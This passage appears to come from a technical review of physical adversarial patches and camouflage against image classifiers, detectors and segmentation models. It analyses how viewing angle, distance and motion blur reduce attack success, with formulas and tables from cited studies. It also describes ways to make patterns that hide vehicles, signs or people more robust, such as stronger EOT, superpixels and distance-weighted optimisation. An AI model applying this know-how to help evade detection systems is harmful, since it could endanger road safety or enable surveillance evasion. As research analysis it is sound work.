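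At short range, the patch's near edge also looks taller than its far edge. If a camera is half a metre from the middle of a patch 20 centimetres wide, and 60 degrees off-centre, the near edge is about 41 centimetres away and the far edge about 59, so the near edge looks 42% taller. From two metres, it looks 9% taller.

A patch on a curved surface can stay partly visible at angles where a flat one disappears. For example, a patch wrapped a quarter of the way around a cylinder, such as a fuel tank, keeps 52% of its head-on width when seen from 60 degrees to the side. That is about the same as a flat patch, but a sixth of the curved patch is hidden behind the bend and the rest is squeezed unevenly. From 90 degrees, a flat patch is edge-on and invisible, while the curved one still shows half of its pattern, compressed into 21% of its head-on width. When one part of an object hides another, this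 is called self-occlusion. It can also affect flat patches. From low in front, a truck's cab may hide a patch on the cargo bed.

The angle also determines which parts of a vehicle the camera sees. From above, it sees mostly the roof of a truck, but from lower down it also sees the wheels, windows and doors, which a roof patch leaves unchanged. In the simulated tests of *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025), several patterns that cover a car's body were also less effective from low angles than from high ones. The paper attributes this to the fact that a higher camera often sees only camouflaged surfaces, without the features that detectors rely on.

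### Printed patches on seven objects

Yuan and Zhang compared predictions about viewing angle with real photographs. In simplified notation, the operational envelope they set out to measure is

$$\mathcal{E}=\{v\in V \mid S(v)=1\}$$

Here *v* is one viewing condition, made up of the camera's orientation, its direction and distance from the object, and its lens settings. *V* is the set of all conditions considered, and *S(v)* is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. Nobody can test every condition, so the researchers sorted a sample of views into bins by distance and angle and calculated the ASR in each.

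The researchers used three road signs (stop, slow and speed limit) and four everyday items (a binder, a laptop, an envelope and a book). They photographed each one from many positions and rebuilt the scene with 3D Gaussian splatting. They then chose one view of each object, the anchor view, and computed a patch that would make an image classifier output a particular wrong label. They printed the patch, attached it to the object and took more photographs. They worked with about 305 images per scene.

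For each photograph of the patched object, they estimated the camera's position and made two artificial versions of the same view. For the first, they rendered the 3D reconstruction with the patch attached to the object's surface. For the second, they used a common shortcut, warping a flat image of the patch to suit the view and pasting it onto a rendering without the patch.

| Distance | Angle | ASR in photographs | ASR with flat overlay | ASR in 3D reconstruction |
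|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 0–15° | 62.57% | 50.02% | 58.55% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22% | 57.66% | 31.71% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19% | 59.85% | 0.00% |
| 1–3 m | 0–15° | 60.71% | 44.47% | 63.74% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96% | 47.19% | 53.40% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.89% | 55.60% | 61.63% |
| Over 3 m | 0–15° | 24.70% | 13.89% | 42.17% |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.24% | 8.33% | 34.79% |
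| All | All | 45.26% | 51.72% | 45.96% |

The printed patches almost never worked when the camera was less than a metre away and more than 45 degrees off-centre, yet the flat overlay predicted success in 59.85% of those views. Yuan and Zhang explain that an overlaid patch keeps too much of its head-on appearance. Published success rates that rely on overlays may therefore exaggerate how well patches work from the side. The camera was so close that a shortage of pixels is unlikely to be why the printed patches failed. It is more plausible that the pattern was distorted or partly out of view.

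At one to three metres, angles beyond 45 degrees did not weaken the attack. The patches succeeded in 66.89% of these photographs, compared with 60.71% of those taken near head-on. Yuan and Zhang do not explain this exception. Chance differences in lighting or printing are probably not the cause, because the reconstruction gave a similar figure, 61.63%, for the same camera positions. The mix of objects may be responsible. If the close, slanted photographs mostly show books and envelopes and the more distant ones mostly road signs, the two groups differ in their patches as well as their distances. The stronger perspective distortion at close range may contribute, but it seems too small to reduce a success rate of 67% to almost zero.

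Other physical tests have also produced irregular results. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* reports a general decline with distance, interrupted by large spikes, for printed patches on cut-outs of people. It suggests ambient light and losses in the imaging process as possible causes of the spikes.

Beyond three metres, the reconstruction overestimated the patches' success by 15 to 17 percentage points. Yuan and Zhang suspect that small errors in the reconstruction or the camera's estimated position matter more when the object covers fewer pixels. They therefore base their main conclusions on shorter distances. The reconstruction's overall average success rate of 45.96% is very close to the true 45.26%, but partly because errors in different bins cancel out.

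The table has no row for views beyond both three metres and 45 degrees, so the experiment did not test long range and steep tilt together. It also counted a photograph as a failure if the classifier gave a wrong label other than the one the attacker wanted, so the patches may have caused more errors than the figures show.

### What widens the envelope

Yuan and Zhang next used reconstructions to test many more views than they could have photographed. They added a patch to each of 59 scenes of everyday objects from CO3D, a public dataset, and rendered 2,457 views per scene, changing one aspect of the view at a time. Success was highest near the anchor view and fell as the camera moved around, above or away from the object. Rolling the camera about its line of sight had less effect because it rotates the patch in the image without squashing it. Patches meant only to make a classifier drop the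 right label or a detector miss the object worked over a wider range of views than patches meant to produce a particular label. Larger patches succeeded more often but still failed when viewed at a slant.

They also varied the strength of EOT, the optimisation over random changes of view. Without EOT, patches had almost no success away from the anchor view. A weak version, which rotated the training images by up to 5 degrees and rescaled them by up to 5%, helped only slightly. A stronger version rotated the images by up to 20 degrees, rescaled them to between 0.7 and 1.25 times their size, and added more perspective distortion, which imitates tilting. This considerably widened the range of views from which patches worked. Extending the rotations to 30 degrees and the scales to between 0.6 and 1.4, with twice as many views at each step, did not consistently improve the results further.

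Geometric changes contributed most to the patches' success. Patches optimised with only cropping, perspective, rotation, shifting and scaling worked over nearly the same range of angles as those optimised with the full set of changes. Patches optimised with only blur, noise and compression, or with only reduced resolution and coarser pixel values, had a success rate close to zero in most views. The full set covered a wider range of distances than geometric changes alone, so the other changes help somewhat when combined with them.

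These results are about how a patch is prepared. Blur in the camera's image can still weaken the attack, and in Shao's experiment a slight blur nearly halved a patch's success rate. Even a patch unaffected by blur will still fail from the side if its designer never considered that view.

Limiting how much the patch changes the object's pixel values hardly narrowed the range of viewing angles at which the attack worked, so an attacker may be able to use a less garish pattern without losing angles. The choice of object mattered far more. When Yuan and Zhang moved a patch to a different object of the same kind, such as from one book to another, it produced the chosen label only slightly more often than an object with no patch did.

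The envelope also depends on the camera's path and the detector. In 28 scenes filmed from Waymo's self-driving cars, patches on traffic signs had lopsided envelopes. A car passes a roadside sign on one side, and the anchor view was already slanted, so moving the camera one way could turn the patch further away from it, while moving it the other way did not. YOLOv8 and RT-DETR also responded differently to the same changes of view, so a patch that hides a sign equally well from both in one image may work against each over quite different stretches of the same drive.

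### A roof decal seen from above and from the side

For a decal on a flat roof, θ is the nadir angle, the angle between the camera's line of sight and straight down. Shrestha and colleagues reported the success of their measured-ink decal at different nadir angles. The figures below are for the segmentation model SegFormer-B0 in their simulated city.

| Nadir angle | Decal's apparent length, relative to overhead | Camera distance at the same altitude, relative to overhead | Attackable images | Success rate |
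|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10° | 100% | 1.0 | 357 | 28.9% |
| 10–20° | 97% | 1.0 | 217 | 22.6% |
| 20–30° | 91% | 1.1 | 192 | 17.2% |
| 30–40° | 82% | 1.2 | 394 | 7.4% |
| 40–50° | 71% | 1.4 | 328 | 4.0% |
| 50–60° | 57% | 1.7 | 228 | 0.9% |
| 60–70° | 42% | 2.4 | 80 | 0.0% |

*The second and third columns come from the cosine at the middle of each range. The second leaves out the further shrinkage caused by distance. An image is attackable if the model finds the vehicle without the decal.*

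As the camera moves off-centre, the attack's success rate falls much faster than the decal's apparent length. At 40 to 50 degrees, the decal still appears 71% as long as it does from overhead, but its success rate is only about a seventh of the overhead rate. An ordinary cargo marking of the same size caused almost no misses at any angle, so the decline comes from the optimised decal losing its effect, not from a general change in how easy vehicles are to miss.

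Foreshortening is only one reason for the decline. The team had optimised the decal on images within 8 degrees of straight down, and every row of the table after the first covers angles outside that range. The table therefore doesn't show how well a decal optimised for wider angles could work.

Distance is another reason, because the simulated camera used the same altitudes at every angle. It was therefore farther from the vehicle in slanted views, and the decal covered fewer pixels. The team excluded vehicles that looked too small, which probably removed many of the most distant slanted views but only reduced the problem. The zero in the last row is also uncertain. Even if the 80 images were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 4%. The images show only three vehicles, so they are not independent, and the true rate could be higher.

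Several other segmentation models showed a similar decline, but the four detectors did not. Their miss rates stayed between zero and 11% at all angles, and two of those rates rose at angles beyond 55 degrees. At 65 degrees, the detector RetinaNet missed 5.5% of vehicles with the decal and 5.4% with the ordinary marking, so these rates don't show that the decal worked against detectors from the side.

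### Patches designed for many angles

In *AngleRoCL*, Ji, Fu and colleagues (2025) set out to make patches that work when viewed from the side. Their patches make a detector report a stop sign where there is none, rather than hide an object. The team generated them with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, using prompts such as "a blue square stop sign".

The method adds an artificial word to the prompt. At each training step, Stable Diffusion generates a patch, and the computer warps it to imitate one of nine horizontal viewing angles, from 75 degrees on one side to 75 on the other. The detector YOLOv5 then scores how much the result resembles a stop sign. The optimiser uses that score to adjust the numbers that represent the artificial word, and leaves Stable Diffusion unchanged. Adding plain-language phrases about being detectable from many angles made the patches worse.

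Ji and colleagues tested five detectors and averaged the attack success rate (ASR) over all the angles they tested. They added the artificial word to prompts from two earlier methods, NDDA and MAGIC. NDDA changes features such as a sign's colour or shape, and MAGIC also adapts the patch to its surroundings.

| Patches | Simulated, up to 90° either side | Printed, up to 70° either side |
|---|---|---|
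| NDDA | 23.79% | 28.37% |
| NDDA with the learned word | 36.02% | 51.75% |
| MAGIC | 26.26% | 22.72% |
| MAGIC with the learned word | 32.51% | 65.86% |

The team printed the patches on ordinary office paper and photographed them beside a road at a fixed distance. The learned word improved both methods in both settings. The two columns are not directly comparable, because the simulation includes nearly edge-on views, in which any flat patch almost vanishes, and because the team selected 25 matched sets of patches to print. The printed results matter more, because the simulation relies on warped overlays, which Yuan and Zhang found unreliable at steep angles.

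The gain varied between detectors. With the learned word, the printed MAGIC patches succeeded 89.6% of the time against RT-DETR and 27.7% against YOLOv3. The training covered only horizontal angles, so the patches may not work against a camera looking down. When the team optimised a patch's pixels directly instead of learning a word, the patch worked well at the training angles and on the training detector but poorly at other angles and on other detectors. A patch optimised for a few angles may therefore fail at angles between them.

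These gains may not carry over to patches that hide objects. In the simulation, pictures of an ordinary stop sign generated without the learned word scored 60.35% on the same measure. A patch that keeps some features of a stop sign therefore benefits from the detector's existing ability to recognise signs at a slant. A patch meant to hide a truck has to overcome the detector's ability to recognise trucks, including from parts the patch doesn't cover.

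### Covering the whole surface

Adversarial camouflage suffers less from foreshortening because another part of the pattern comes into view as one side turns away. In physical tests reported in *AdvTiles* (2026), people wearing clothes with an optimised pattern evaded a person detector more than 90% of the time from most angles around a full circle. Ordinary camouflage clothing had almost no effect. Another optimised design, AdvCaT, worked well from some directions and poorly from others, so covering the whole body does not guarantee that an attack works equally well from every angle.

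Lou and colleagues tested vehicle camouflage by photographing a toy car from all sides, with the camera pitched at 30 and 60 degrees, taking about 1,200 images per design. Averaged over three levels of light, their camouflage reduced the AP of the detector YOLOv3 from 91.3% to 28.4%. The best rival design, ACTIVE, reduced it to 32.8%, and the weakest, DTA, only to 83.3%. These averages combine all directions, so a design could still be less effective from some sides.

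The success of a full-coverage attack also depends on which model it faces. Lou and colleagues computed their camouflage against YOLOv3, and in their driving simulator it cut that detector's AP from 52.5% to 2.3%. It had much less effect on two large general-purpose vision models, lowering AP from 89.9% to 74.2% for DINO and from 93.9% to 67.5% for GLIP.

A test on a full-size car gave more moderate results. In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) stuck printed camouflage onto an Audi and filmed it with a six-camera rig modelled on those of self-driving cars. The models they attacked combine all six images into a map of the surroundings seen from above, called a bird's-eye view (BEV). The team collected 150 samples, from various directions and distances, for each of three finishes: normal paint,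 their own camouflage and an older design called CNCA.

| Model | ASR with CNCA | ASR with the new camouflage |
|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer-base | 30.0% | 49.6% |
| BEVFormer-small | 29.5% | 47.0% |
| BEVDet-R50 | 42.8% | 64.4% |
| BEVDet-R50-CBGS | 35.0% | 42.1% |

The new camouflage beat CNCA by 7 to 22 points. CNCA targets single-camera detectors, and Lyu and colleagues did not adapt it, but it still hid the car in 30% to 43% of the cases in which the model had found the car in normal paint. The test had no plain or random wrap as a control, so it is unclear how much of either result comes from optimisation and how much from the car looking unusual. The cameras were also at car height, so the test did not cover views from above.

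In simulation, the team also compared their camouflage with an existing patch made for 3D detectors. BEVFormer-base's AP was 61.8% for the plain car, 60.1% with the patch and 19.1% with the camouflage. The gap between the patch and the camouflage probably overstates the benefit of covering the whole car, because the team used the patch as released, without re-optimising it for the new conditions.

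Full coverage costs more than a patch and is harder to apply. The pattern fits the shape of one vehicle, so an attacker who wants to protect a different type has to optimise it again. Lyu and colleagues needed about 20 hours on one high-end graphics processor to optimise theirs. Printing enough material for the whole body and fitting flat sheets over curved panels is probably a bigger burden than the computing. The fitting deforms the sheets, and the team has not measured how much this weakens the attack.

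Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, add that the usual methods require an exact 3D model of the vehicle and precise camera and lighting data. These are usually available only in a simulator, and a pattern computed there may not work as well on the real vehicle. Their method edits ordinary photographs of vehicles and needs no 3D model. However, its optimisation does not require the paint to match between views, so it provides no direct way to make a single paint job work from every side.

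## How does distance weaken the pattern?

A pattern looks smaller from further away, which can weaken an attack in three ways. The sensor blends fine details together. The pattern may fill too little of the area the model uses to make a decision. It may also appear at a different size from the one its designer planned for, which can happen when the camera moves closer too. But distance makes the object itself harder to detect, so some attacks appear to grow stronger at long range.

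### From metres to pixels

A panel's width in an image is proportional to its real width and inversely proportional to its distance:

$$n=\frac{f\,w}{d}$$

Here *w* is the panel's width in metres, *d* its distance from the camera in metres, and *n* its width in pixels. The camera's focal length in pixels, *f*, follows from the width of the image in pixels, *W*, and the horizontal field of view, φ:

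$$f=\frac{W/2}{\tan(\varphi/2)}$$

Shrestha and colleagues used a simulated camera with an image 1,280 pixels wide and an 84-degree field of view, so *f* is about 711 pixels. Their two-metre roof decal is therefore 71 pixels wide from 20 metres, 36 from 40 metres and 24 from 60 metres. Doubling the distance halves the decal's width in the image and reduces its area to a quarter.

The ground sample distance is the width of surface that one pixel covers. When the camera faces the surface squarely, it equals *d/f*. At 40 metres, this is 40/711, or about 0.056 metres.

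A result in metres applies only to the camera that produced it. If the same camera had a field of view of 30 degrees, its focal length would be about 2,390 pixels, and the decal would be 36 pixels wide at 134 metres instead of at 40 metres. But a detector that shrinks the frame from 1,280 to 640 pixels across halves the decal's width in pixels.

Researchers can also use the formula to convert distances in scale-model tests to real ones. A 1:24 toy car photographed from 20 to 50 centimetres, as in the tests by Lou's group, covers as many pixels as a real car photographed by the same camera from about 5 to 12 metres, so those tests represent fairly short distances.

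### Why fine detail disappears

Each pixel records the average of the light that falls on it. At 40 metres, a pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of a panel. If the panel has black and white stripes, each 2.8 centimetres wide, a pixel takes in equal amounts of black and white and records grey. Stripes 5.6 centimetres wide may show up when their edges line up with those of the pixels, but if the camera shifts by half a pixel, every pixel is again half black and half white. A light-dark pair has to be more than two pixels wide to show up reliably.

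For a pattern that varies smoothly between light and dark, averaging leaves this fraction of the contrast:

$$C=\left|\frac{\sin(\pi/p)}{\pi/p}\right|$$

where *p* is the number of pixels in one light-dark cycle. The pattern keeps 90% of its contrast with four pixels per cycle, 64% with two and none with one. Between one and two pixels per cycle, some contrast remains, but the sensor can record it as a false, coarser pattern. Many cameras have a filter that blurs the light slightly to prevent this, which removes a little more detail.

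Shrestha and colleagues' decal is a grid of 256 by 256 cells. The number of cells that fall side by side within one pixel is

$$\rho=\frac{R\,g}{w}=\frac{256\times0.056}{2.0}=7.17$$

where *R* is the number of cells along one side and *g* is the ground sample distance. Each pixel therefore averages about 51 cells (7.17 squared), and the image holds roughly 1,300 pixels of a pattern that had 65,536 cells. The grid could hold 128 light-dark cycles from one side to the other, but the image can hold at most 18. A blotch 20 centimetres across is still nearly four pixels wide, so the camera records its position and approximate colour but little of its outline.

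Shrinking a picture on a computer does not fully imitate this process. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World*, argue that the difference between a digitally shrunken pattern and a distant one grows with range, so attackers optimise for the wrong appearance. They built a simulator that adds haze, the blur from the filter and the sensor, and the sharpening and contrast changes that cameras apply afterwards. It has only 15 parameters, which they fitted to photographs they took of printed images from various distances.

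Haze mixes the sky's colour into the pattern's and reduces contrast exponentially with distance. Visibility is commonly defined as the distance at which contrast falls to 2%. With a visibility of 10 kilometres, a pattern 40 metres away loses under 2% of its contrast. In fog with a visibility of 200 metres, the same pattern would lose more than half. Unless the weather is bad, haze therefore matters much less than the shortage of pixels at the distances in most patch experiments.

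### Too small, or the wrong size

Coarse shapes survive averaging, but they can still become too small to influence the model. Many networks compute each output from a limited window of the image, called the receptive field. In an invented example with a window 100 pixels wide, the two-metre decal fills half of the window's area from 20 metres but only 6% from 60 metres. The rest of the window then shows the truck's outline, its shadow and the road, which the decal doesn't change. Some newer models can use the whole image, but a small pattern still supplies less of the evidence.

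A pattern that appears large and sharp enough in the image may still fail if the optimiser didn't try it at that size. The optimiser finds shapes that affect the model at the sizes it tries, and those shapes may have little effect at other sizes.

Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020) provide evidence of this mismatch in *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*. They digitally placed patches on aircraft in satellite and other aerial images to hide the aircraft from the detector YOLOv2, and used random noise of the same size as a control. A large patch, a fifth as wide and high as the box around the aircraft, reduced AP to 5.6%, compared with 52.3% for noise. A patch half that width reduced AP to 37.8%, compared with 94.0% for noise. The optimised pattern therefore lowered AP by 47 points more than noise did at the large size and 56 points more at the small size, so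 the smaller size did not weaken it. But when the team shrank the large patch to the small size, it lowered AP by only 23.6 points more than noise did, less than half the effect of the patch designed for that size.

Shrestha and colleagues cite this study as evidence that patches weaken with distance. However, the study changed the size of the patch relative to the aircraft, whereas moving a camera away shrinks both together in the image. The study also used no printed patches.

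Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, found a more extreme result in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022). They inserted a digital patch into a satellite image, which caused the detector Faster R-CNN to report many false objects and miss real ones nearby. Shrinking the patch from 160 to about 143 pixels (89.5% of its original size) removed the effect completely. Moving a camera 12% further away would shrink a real patch by the same amount.

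Resizing blends neighbouring pixels, so it may have caused that failure by spoiling a pattern that relied on pixel-sized detail. A lack of pixels can't explain it, because 143 pixels is still a lot. The attack also failed when the team shrank the background image but not the patch. This suggests the cause was a mismatch in scale between the patch and the image, although detectors often resize their input, so the patch's pixels may have changed too.

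The team illustrated the result with a single image and used EOT for only one of its patches, which it optimised at random scales from half to double size. That patch did no better. The test therefore shows how fragile a patch can be but doesn't establish how fragile patches usually are.

These results are easier to compare in pixels. With Shrestha and colleagues' camera, a two-metre panel would be 160 pixels wide from about 9 metres, much closer than any view in their simulation. Hartnett and colleagues printed their patches about 1.2 metres wide. In satellite images like those they used for optimisation, where each pixel covers 0.3 metres, a patch that size would be about 4 pixels wide instead of 160. They suspect the printed patches failed in flights over a desert mainly because of changes in scale.

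### When the camera comes closer

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) compared two versions of an attack that hides stop signs from YOLOv2. They optimised one for signs 30 to 100 pixels wide and the other for signs 30 to 416 pixels wide, then tested both in a driving simulator.

| Distance | Success when optimised for 30–100 pixels | Success when optimised for 30–416 pixels |
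|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 6.7% | 98.6% |
| 5–10 m | 37.1% | 6.1% |
| 10–15 m | 68.3% | 0% |
| 15–20 m | 81.1% | 1.0% |
| 20–25 m | 100% | 58.5% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 99.1% |
| 30–35 m | 100% | 100% |

The first version weakened steadily as the car approached. Scale mismatch could be the cause, because the sign grew larger in the image than the sizes used in the optimisation. Lost detail can't be, because the camera recorded more of the pattern's detail at closer range. A closer camera also records the sign's own shape and lettering more clearly, which gives the detector more evidence to counter the pattern's effect.

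The second version, optimised for a wider range of sizes, worked at the shortest and longest distances but hardly at all between 5 and 20 metres. The optimisation may have found one solution for large signs and another for small ones, but none for the sizes in between. Wang and colleagues add that including very small signs makes the optimisation more difficult because they are hard to attack. The table also has no results for a clean sign, so the high rates at long range may partly reflect signs that the detector would have missed anyway.

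An attack that edits the image file avoids this problem because its pattern does not shrink with distance. In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (2024), van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf added a faint pattern to every frame of thermal video to hide military and civilian vehicles from YOLOv3. They optimised the pattern on vehicles 1,500 metres away and tested it at seven other distances from 1,000 to 4,500 metres. It cut the detector's mean average precision by 89% on average and by at least 78% at every distance. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect.

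The vehicles varied greatly in size, but the added pattern was always the same size in pixels. A change in the target's size therefore does not necessarily defeat an attack if the pattern stays the same size. A printed pattern shrinks and grows in the image with the vehicle, so it lacks this advantage.

### A roof decal from 19 to 63 metres

Again using SegFormer-B0, Shrestha and colleagues measured how their decal's success changed with altitude. They used only views from almost directly overhead so that changes in angle would not affect the result.

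| Altitude | Ground sample distance | Decal's width | Attackable images | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19–30 m | 2.7–4.2 cm | 75–47 pixels | 68 | 69.1% |
| 30–40 m | 4.2–5.6 cm | 47–36 pixels | 55 | 18.2% |
| 40–50 m | 5.6–7.0 cm | 36–28 pixels | 60 | 6.7% |
| 50–63 m | 7.0–8.9 cm | 28–23 pixels | 55 | 3.6% |

*The second and third columns come from the formulas above and ignore the height of the vehicle.*

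The success rate fell by almost three-quarters from the first row to the second, although the decal still covered dozens of pixels in each direction. In the last row, the decal succeeded in 2 of 55 images.

Lost detail, the explanation given by Shrestha and colleagues, probably accounts for only part of the decline. They smoothed the pattern during optimisation to suit a ground sample distance of 5.6 centimetres, which corresponds to an altitude of about 40 metres. Most of the remaining detail should therefore have been visible throughout the first two rows, although its contrast would have fallen as it approached the two-pixel limit. A mismatch of scale does not obviously explain the decline either, because the optimisation images came from the same range of altitudes.

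The decal covers the same share of the vehicle from any altitude, so coverage alone can't explain the decline either. Coverage is relevant because the decal acts mainly on the area beneath it. Across the whole test set, it made the model lose 11.1% of the visible vehicle pixels under the decal and only 1.9% elsewhere. One possible explanation for the decline is that the model relies more on the vehicle's outline and surroundings when the vehicle appears small, and more on the roof's surface when it appears large, but the experiment does not test this.

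An ordinary cargo marking caused almost no misses at any altitude. The team does not give results by altitude for the plain grey square, a tougher control, so some of the 69.1% may come from covering the roof. As in the test of viewing angles, the images show only three vehicles. For the detector RetinaNet, the decal and the cargo marking gave similar miss rates at every altitude, so the decal had no clear effect that distance could weaken.

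### Why some attacks seem stronger from further away

A distant object also covers fewer pixels, which can hide a weakening attack. Wang and colleagues printed full-size stop signs and filmed them with a phone from a road, using at least 400 frames for each range of distances. The table shows how often YOLOv5 missed a clean sign, a sign with an existing attack pattern, and a sign with their improved version of the pattern.

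| Distance | Clean sign missed | Existing pattern missed | Improved pattern missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 0% | 8.8% | 16.5% |
| 5–10 m | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10–15 m | 0% | 0% | 4.3% |
| 15–20 m | 0% | 0.3% | 47.2% |
| 20–25 m | 1.3% | 11.8% | 93.4% |
| 25–30 m | 10.6% | 51.6% | 99.7% |
| 30–35 m | 47.7% | 96.1% | 100% |
| 35–40 m | 74.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–45 m | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Beyond 40 metres, the detector missed every sign, whether it was clean or carried either pattern. Compared with the clean sign, the improved pattern added 92 percentage points to the miss rate at 20–25 metres, 52 at 30–35 metres and nothing beyond 40. Its effect therefore peaked at middle distances, although the raw miss rate kept rising with distance.

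The team improved the pattern by changing how often the optimisation used each sign size. Earlier attacks used every size within a range equally often. But when a car approaches at a steady speed, the sign appears small for much longer than it appears large, because its apparent size grows slowly at first and then very quickly. The number of frames at a given size is proportional to one over the size squared, so the camera records nearly a hundred times as many frames of the sign between 30 and 31 pixels wide as between 300 and 301. The team matched the optimisation to this distribution and left out distances too short for the car to stop. The new pattern worked much better from 15 to 30 metres but still failed between 5 and 15.

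Distance can also strengthen an attack before the detector starts to miss clean objects. In *AdvSerial* (2026), a person with an adversarial pattern walked from 5 to 30 metres from a camera. In good light, the detectors reliably found an unpatterned person across their effective ranges, but their confidence in the patterned person fell steadily with distance. Faster R-CNN and a transformer-based detector were more reliable at close range than at medium and long range. A person appears smaller at a distance, which gives a detector less evidence, and here that apparently outweighed the pattern's loss of detail.

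Other results follow no simple trend. *FCA* (2021), a simulated test of camouflage covering a whole car, reports complete success in most cases at distances of 1.5, 3 and 20 units, but less success at around 10. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) found that a patch worn by a person worked better from 1 to 1.5 metres than from half a metre. Success need not fall smoothly with distance, because the pattern and the object lose their influence on the detector at different rates.

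### Patterns designed for several distances

Building a pattern from larger areas of flat colour can make it more resistant to shrinking. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* does this with superpixels, groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. An algorithm called SLIC finds the groups and gives each one a single colour. It runs throughout the optimisation, so the boundaries and colours of the groups can change as the patch improves.

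The researchers first tested the patches digitally on photographs of people, using YOLOv2. Two superpixel patches reduced AP to 22.2% and 16.3%, compared with 25.0% for AdvPatch and 92.2% for random noise. Grouping the pixels only after optimisation gave 30.6%, so simplifying a finished patch weakens it. Patches with fewer than about 1,000 groups were ineffective. The superpixel patches' advantage over AdvPatch is fairly small and may partly reflect the many combinations of settings the researchers tried for them.

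The two patches had 4,000 and 3,600 groups. If the groups were equal squares, there would be about 60 along each side, so a patch must be at least 60 pixels wide in the image for each group to fill one pixel. With Shrestha and colleagues' camera, a two-metre panel is narrower than 60 pixels beyond about 24 metres. Superpixels remove the finest detail, but these patches still contain far more detail than a distant camera can record.

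In the physical test, the researchers showed the patches on a screen in front of life-size cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities, which kept the pose, position and lighting the same for every patch. They filmed from 2 to 9 metres away and also tested a blank screen and random noise. The superpixel patches lowered the detector's score more than AdvPatch did at most distances, but their effect also declined irregularly with distance, so the results do not establish that superpixels slow the decline. The researchers did not report results from physical tests against detectors not used for the optimisation because they were too weak.

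Cheng and colleagues found that coarse shapes alone don't solve the problem, because the broad shapes that work at short range conflict with those that work at long range. Their method uses broad shapes for long range, where only they remain visible, and fine detail for short range. It first optimises mostly on distant views, then mostly on close ones, with a penalty for changing the broad shapes. For close views, it also applies smaller pieces of the pattern, so that the optimiser has less influence on the overall design.

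They report that the resulting patterns were effective in physical tests against YOLOv5 and two other detectors. With their phone camera, none of the detectors they used could reliably find even ordinary pedestrians beyond about 41 metres, so a pattern could make little difference at longer range. A camera with a narrower field of view would extend that limit.

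## Does motion blur erase the attack?

Motion blur removes fine detail from a pattern, but attacks have survived it in the few physical tests that produced noticeable blur. The loss depends on how far and in which direction the image moves across the sensor during the exposure. In good light the image often moves less than a pixel, but in dim light it can move several pixels. Blur also makes the object itself harder to recognise, so a high miss rate in blurred images does not prove that the pattern still works.

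### How movement smears an image

A sensor collects light for as long as the exposure lasts. If the image shifts during that time, each pixel mixes the light from a line of neighbouring points. Guo, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Watch out! Motion is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks*, imitate this by making *N* copies of a sharp image, shifting each one a little further along the path of movement, and averaging them. With equal weights, the result is

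$$B(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} I(x-s_i)$$

where *I* is the sharp image, *sᵢ* is the shift of copy *i*, and *B(x)* is the blurred value at point *x*.

*TPatch* (Zhu, Ji and colleagues, 2023), a study of patches that respond to blur, uses the same average but applies it to amounts of light instead of stored pixel values. The results differ because image files store brightness on a curved scale. If a pixel receives white light for half of the exposure and none for the other half, the file stores about 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, not 0.5. A smear of black and white therefore looks paler than averaging the pixel values would make it.

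The length of the smear in pixels, *b*, depends on the kind of movement:

$$b_{\text{turn}}=f\,\omega\,t\qquad b_{\text{sideways}}=\frac{f\,v\,t}{d}\qquad b_{\text{approach}}=\frac{r\,v\,t}{d}$$

*f* is the focal length in pixels, *t* the exposure time in seconds, *v* the speed in metres per second and *d* the distance to the object in metres. ω is the rate at which the camera pans or tilts, in radians per second. In a straight approach, the point the camera is heading for stays still in the image and everything else spreads outwards from it. *r* is the distance in pixels from this point, called the centre of expansion. The formulas assume that the camera moves only a small part of the distance *d* during one exposure, and the first applies near the middle of the image.

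The table below uses the camera from Shrestha and colleagues' simulation, which has a focal length of 711 pixels. The panel is two metres wide and 40 metres away, so it is 36 pixels wide in the image.

| Movement | Blur at 1/1000 s | Blur at 1/50 s |
|---|---|---|
| Camera turns at 20 degrees per second | 0.25 pixels | 5.0 pixels |
| Camera or panel moves sideways at 10 m/s | 0.18 pixels | 3.6 pixels |
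| Camera approaches at 10 m/s, point 300 pixels from the centre of expansion | 0.08 pixels | 1.5 pixels |
| Same approach, edge of a panel centred on that point | 0.005 pixels | 0.09 pixels |

At the short exposure, every smear is much smaller than a pixel, so the sensor's ordinary averaging removes more detail than the movement does. At the long exposure, turning and sideways movement cause significant blur, but approaching at this speed barely blurs the object straight ahead.

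The blur's length relative to the pattern matters more than its length in pixels. In a fiftieth of a second, a panel moving sideways at 10 metres per second travels 20 centimetres, a tenth of its width. That proportion is the same at any distance and with any lens, because both scale the smear and the panel equally. When the camera turns, however, the smear stays the same length in pixels while the panel shrinks with distance. From 80 metres, the smear is still 5 pixels long but the panel is only 18 pixels wide, so the smear grows from 14% of the panel's width to 28%.

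### Which details disappear

For a pattern that varies smoothly between light and dark, a steady, straight movement leaves this fraction of the contrast:

$$C=\left|\frac{\sin(\pi b/p)}{\pi b/p}\right|$$

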